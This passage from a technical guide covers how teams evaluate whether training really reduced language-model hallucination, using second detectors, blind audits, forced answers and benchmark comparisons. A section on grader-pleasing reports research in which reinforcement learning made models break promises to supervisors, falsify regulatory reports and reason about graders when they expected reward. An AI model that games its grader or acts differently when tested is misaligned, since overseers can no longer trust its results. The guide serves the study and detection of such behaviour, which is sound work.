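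This experiment shows that a high AUC on existing answers does not make a probe safe to optimise. It is much weaker evidence about hallucination, because the task involved arithmetic rather than facts about the world, and the model was tiny. It also does not test Goodfire's main safeguard, which is to read the reward from a fixed copy of the model. The researchers instead reloaded their copy from the latest checkpoint in each round.

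The multiplied reward is also hard to apply to long factual answers, which have no exact check, so it works better for short questions with reference answers. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) uses a related design for answers based on retrieved documents. It scores each answer by its overlap with a reference answer and combines this score with a penalty from a frozen classifier applied to the model's attention heads.

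A team that wants to use probes on long answers can limit the risk by reading the reward from a frozen copy of the model and keeping the monitoring probes out of the reward. It could also collect fresh labels from a search-based grader every few checkpoints to detect a fall in recall like the one Wong and colleagues found.

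## Judging the finished model

A lower hallucination rate at the end of training may partly reflect errors that the training detector misses, or answers that the model no longer gives. To find out how much of the improvement is real, a team needs evidence that it did not use to train the model or choose the checkpoint.

### A second detector

The evaluation detector should use a different model and different evidence from the training detector. If the training detector was a Llama model reading search snippets, the evaluation detector could be another company's model reading full web pages. Judge models may favour writing from their own model family, so Artificial Analysis uses judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for AA-Briefcase, a test of office work.

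Using several judges does not help if none of them has the evidence. In AA-Briefcase, the judges that mark work against a list of criteria never see the source files the work cites. They are instructed to assess whether citations are present, specific and well formed, so all three could pass a neat citation to a file that does not support the claim. Artificial Analysis avoids this problem in its legal benchmark by checking the work against the source documents.

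Even when an improvement is real, the two detectors will usually show falls of different sizes. If each detector's error rates stay constant, the detector-error formula gives

change in measured rate = (hit rate − false-alarm rate) × change in true rate

Suppose the true hallucination rate falls from 30% to 10%. A training detector with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% would show a fall of 14 points, while an evaluation detector with a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 15% would show a fall of 11. This difference is not suspicious, because the detectors' error rates explain it. But if the evaluation detector showed a fall of only 2 points, the true rate would have fallen by about 4 points, and most of the improvement shown by the training detector would be false.

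### A blind human audit

Two detectors can still miss the same errors, so people should check a sample of answers as well:

1. Choose prompts at random and collect an answer to each from the starting model and the finished model.
2. Remove the models' names and shuffle the answers.
3. Ask people to check the answers against sources without seeing any detector's verdict.
4. Have two people check some of the same answers independently, to measure how often they agree.
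5. Reveal which model wrote each answer, then calculate each model's hallucination rate and the training detector's hit rate on each model.

The last calculation can show that the measured rate overstates an improvement. Suppose people check 200 answers from each model. They find 60 false answers from the starting model, of which the detector flagged 48, and 50 from the finished model, of which it flagged 20. The number of false answers flagged has fallen by more than half, while the total has fallen by only a sixth.

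An audit of this size can confirm only large changes. If the two hallucination rates are 30% and 20%, the margin of error on the difference is about ±8 points, or somewhat less if the team analyses the answers in pairs. Checking 400 single-claim answers would cost about $3,000 at the price Niwa and colleagues paid.

Blinding is never perfect, because annotators may recognise a model that abstains often or writes short answers. For long answers, the team can make the models harder to recognise by splitting the answers into claims and mixing the claims from both models.

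### Forced answers

Evaluators can check whether the finished model has lost knowledge or only abstains on questions it can answer by asking the same questions twice, once allowing it to abstain and once requiring an answer, as in the monitor's tests. In the invented example below, two trained models have identical results on 1,000 questions when they may abstain.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when forced to answer |
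|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 500 | 400 | 100 | 520 |
| Cautious model | 440 | 160 | 400 | 520 |
| Forgetful model | 440 | 160 | 400 | 450 |

The cautious model retains as much knowledge as the starting model. It withholds about 80 right answers, some of which the team could recover by training with a smaller penalty. The forgetful model has lost 70 right answers that changing the threshold cannot recover. A fall in forced accuracy is therefore the warning sign of lost knowledge. Chen, Asai and colleagues found no such fall after training with their binary reward.

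Forcing a model to answer also shows how well it chooses when to abstain. The cautious model would have answered about 80 of its 400 abstained questions correctly, or 20%, well below the 50% break-even threshold for a penalty of 1. The forgetful model would have answered only 10 of its 400 correctly. It abstains on those questions because it no longer knows the answers, so the lower figure is not evidence of better judgement.

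Open questions suit this test best, because a model that knew nothing would still get about 100 of its 400 forced guesses right if each question had four options. Some models may refuse to guess despite the instruction, and the team should count those refusals separately because the model may still know the answers.

### New subjects, languages and conversations

Training may reduce hallucination only on questions like those in the training data. One way to detect this is to compare a model's scores on questions it could have seen with its scores on questions it could not. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its AA-Omniscience questions and keeps others private. When it launched version 1.1 in October 2026, it compared the net scores of 86 models on both groups. The scores had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average, so there was little sign that models had memorised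 the public questions.

A team can make a similar comparison by leaving whole subjects out of training. If hallucination falls on biographies and geography but not on law, which was left out, the model has learned something narrower than the team intended. The team also needs to check abstention in the omitted subjects, since R-Tuning on factual questions made Llama decline most school mathematics problems.

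Each language needs its own baseline, because a model may know a fact in English but not in Swahili. Artificial Analysis' main index is primarily in English. Its multilingual index covers 16 languages with about 400 questions each, but every question has four options, so it tests what a model knows, not whether it invents answers. A team would do better to translate its own open-ended questions. An improvement only in English suggests that the model has learned a habit tied to the wording of its training prompts. The grader also has to recognise "I don't know" in every language, or it will count abstentions as errors.

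Conversations with several turns are harder than single questions because an early mistake can lead to later ones. *HalluHard*, a benchmark published in February 2026, tests this with 950 conversations about law, research, medicine and coding. It counts a claim as hallucinated if its reference fails or does not support the claim. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in more than 30% of cases with web search and about 60% without it. Anthropic has since released several stronger models, so these figures show how hard the test was in early 2026, not how current models would do.

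The hallucination rate in *HalluHard* also depended on the turn, so a team should report each turn separately. If only the first-turn rate has fallen, the improvement does not extend to later turns. Another useful test is to reply "Are you sure?" to right answers as well as wrong ones. Goodfire's trained model, which rarely defended its true claims, might do badly on this test.

### Guardrail metrics

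The final check should use fresh test sets, because the team has been watching its guardrail metrics for the whole run. If hallucination has fallen but users prefer the starting model's answers, or coding skill has dropped by more than the set limit, the team has replaced one problem with another.

Side effects on tone are easy to overlook. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (the report released with the model), Anthropic describes hallucination as markedly improved compared with Sonnet 4.6, but also reports slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Anthropic does not connect the two changes, but a model that has learned to doubt its own claims could plausibly also start to discourage its users.

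The comparison model should be the same for every metric. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a review of Google's safety report on that model, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Google compared Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that Argon always came out ahead. A training team could mislead itself in the same way by comparing the finished model's hallucination rate with the starting model's, but its helpfulness with a weaker checkpoint's.

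### Can a model learn to please its grader?

All these checks could make the model look better than it is if it behaves differently when it expects to be graded. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied how reinforcement learning affects "reward-seeking", the tendency of a model to base its behaviour on what it believes its grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to observe directly because, when the grader rewards what the developers intended, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that follows the developers' intentions.

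The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what the model believed. They trained two copies of the same checkpoint on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards a certain coding style and users who prefer the opposite style. For the other copy, they swapped the preferences. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how a model behaved, so the model could not simply imitate an example. If R is the share of answers in the first style, the measure is

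gap = logit R(grader prefers it) − logit R(users prefer it)

where logit R is log(R/(1 − R)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The researchers used the logit because a rate that is already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move.

They applied this method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. On average over 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the grader was compared with the users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. Gaps that did not involve the grader changed much less.

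A further experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, then either keep the promise or break it to complete the task. In the documents, the grader and OpenAI's leadership had different preferences, one for honesty and the other for task completion.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
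|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 points to 78, or from about 0.7 to 4.2 on the logit scale. Most of it came from the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty, since the other copy broke the promise about as often as the late checkpoint had before reading any documents. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

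This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its grader, but it bears only indirectly on factual grading. Højmark and colleagues studied one training run, mostly with short coding tasks, and did not test a factuality reward. A factual grader is right most of the time, so a model that scores well with it will usually be truthful. The risk comes from the grader's mistakes, such as accepting vague claims or fake citations that look real. A direct test could tell one copy of a model that the grader checks only the format of citations while users want real sources, and tell another copy that the grader checks whether sources are real while users care only about format. If the first copy invented more citations, reward-seeking would have affected factual accuracy.

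A simpler check is to ask the same factual questions both in the format used for grading and in the middle of ordinary tasks. If the hallucination rate is low only in the grading format, the improvement does not reach users. The concern is realistic, since Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations seem largely to distinguish tests from real use, although this has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

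### Where released models stand

On AA-Omniscience v1.1, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. The hallucination rate is calculated over questions the model did not answer correctly, and it is lowest for Gemini 4 Argon (4%), Gemini 4 Carbon (11%) and Command A+ (14%). These results predate the release of Claude Fable 5.2.

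The definitions make it possible to work out some figures that the rankings omit. With the net score and the hallucination rate written as fractions,

accuracy = (net score + hallucination rate)/(1 + hallucination rate)

For Carbon this gives 0.65/1.11, or about 59%. The table combines the published figures with calculated ones, which are marked "about".

| Model | Net score | Right | Wrong over all questions | Hallucination rate |
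|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | about 59% | about 5% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% |

Per hundred questions, Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more right answers than Carbon but also about 17 more wrong ones. Carbon is much better at declining questions it can't answer correctly. Fable 5.1 is therefore the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

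News reports have confused these measures. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, gives Carbon a rate of 4.2%, whereas Artificial Analysis gives 11%. Voss probably used Argon's figure by mistake, since 4.2% rounds to Argon's 4%. Carbon answers about 4.6% of all questions incorrectly, which is close enough to 4.2% that such an error could easily go unnoticed. Tom's Hardware, in the headline of *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate. It bases this on the net score, which also rewards knowledge, but Argon has a lower hallucination rate.

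Among one developer's models, too, higher accuracy may not come with a lower hallucination rate. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, took first place on Artificial Analysis' overall index and on the original AA-Omniscience, where it scored 40. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that its hallucination rate was 55%, in the middle of the field. By the same calculation, it got about 61% of the questions right and 21% wrong. Artificial Analysis found a strong link between accuracy and size among open-weights models, so a larger model may take first place by answering more questions correctly, without being any better at declining those it would get wrong.

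A combined score can hide a rise in hallucination. Claude Opus 5's net score was 7 points higher than Opus 4.8's, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* attributes the rise to the model answering more often when uncertain. A company that uses the model where errors have serious consequences could be worse off after upgrading, despite the higher net score.

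Some models have nevertheless become much better at abstaining when they don't know the answer. In late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led the original AA-Omniscience with 53% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Argon's 4% rate comes from the newer, harder set of questions, so the two rates are not strictly comparable, but most of the difference is probably real. The low rate does not show how useful Argon is, because a model that abstained on every question would have a rate of zero.

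### What developers disclose about training

Readers can learn little from a model's final scores about how its developer achieved them. According to Mowshowitz, Google's model card for Argon describes the usual variety of data and typical training methods. That is not enough to tell whether Argon's low hallucination rate came from a penalty on wrong answers, relabelled training data or something else. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz also found no meaningful differences between the training summary in Anthropic's newest system card and those in earlier cards.

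Anthropic has disclosed more about how its models reason about graders during training. Højmark and colleagues cite its findings that early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check. A monitor of the model's activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled reinforcement learning episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model did not write about it. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased over training. Anthropic therefore examines activations during training, but these findings do not include hallucination rates for successive checkpoints or the size of any penalty.

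A September 2026 update to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) clarifies which of its alignment tests the company built after training. It adds that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in all settings. Knowing whether a hallucination test was built after training would also help readers judge it, because training cannot have adapted the model to a test that did not yet exist.

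*Baichuan-M3* sets a better example for hallucination itself. Baichuan published its factual reward, the gate that controls it, and the hallucination rates with and without it, so other teams can check the results and try to reproduce them.

### Using errors found after release

Public accounts give little detail on how developers use the false answers that surface after release. These errors are useful because they come from real use, but they are a biased sample. Users report only the mistakes they notice, so a plausible false date may go unreported for months. The number of reports also rises when more people use the model. To estimate a hallucination rate, a team also needs a random sample of conversations, collected with users' permission.

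It is usually safer to treat a reported error as an example of a type of question than to add the corrected answer to the next fine-tuning dataset. Many reported errors concern facts that the model does not know, and Gekhman and colleagues found that learning such facts through fine-tuning can increase hallucination elsewhere. If users report several invented court cases, the team can write new questions about obscure and non-existent cases and use them in reinforcement learning, where the model can earn a reward for abstaining.

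The team should also keep some of the new questions out of training. Suppose it writes 400 questions about court cases, trains on 200 and tests on the other 200. If hallucination falls from 40% to 10% on the first group but only to 38% on the second, the model has learned the answers to the first 200 questions and will probably keep inventing other cases. Once the team uses the second group to adjust training, that group is no longer an independent test, and the next model will need new questions.
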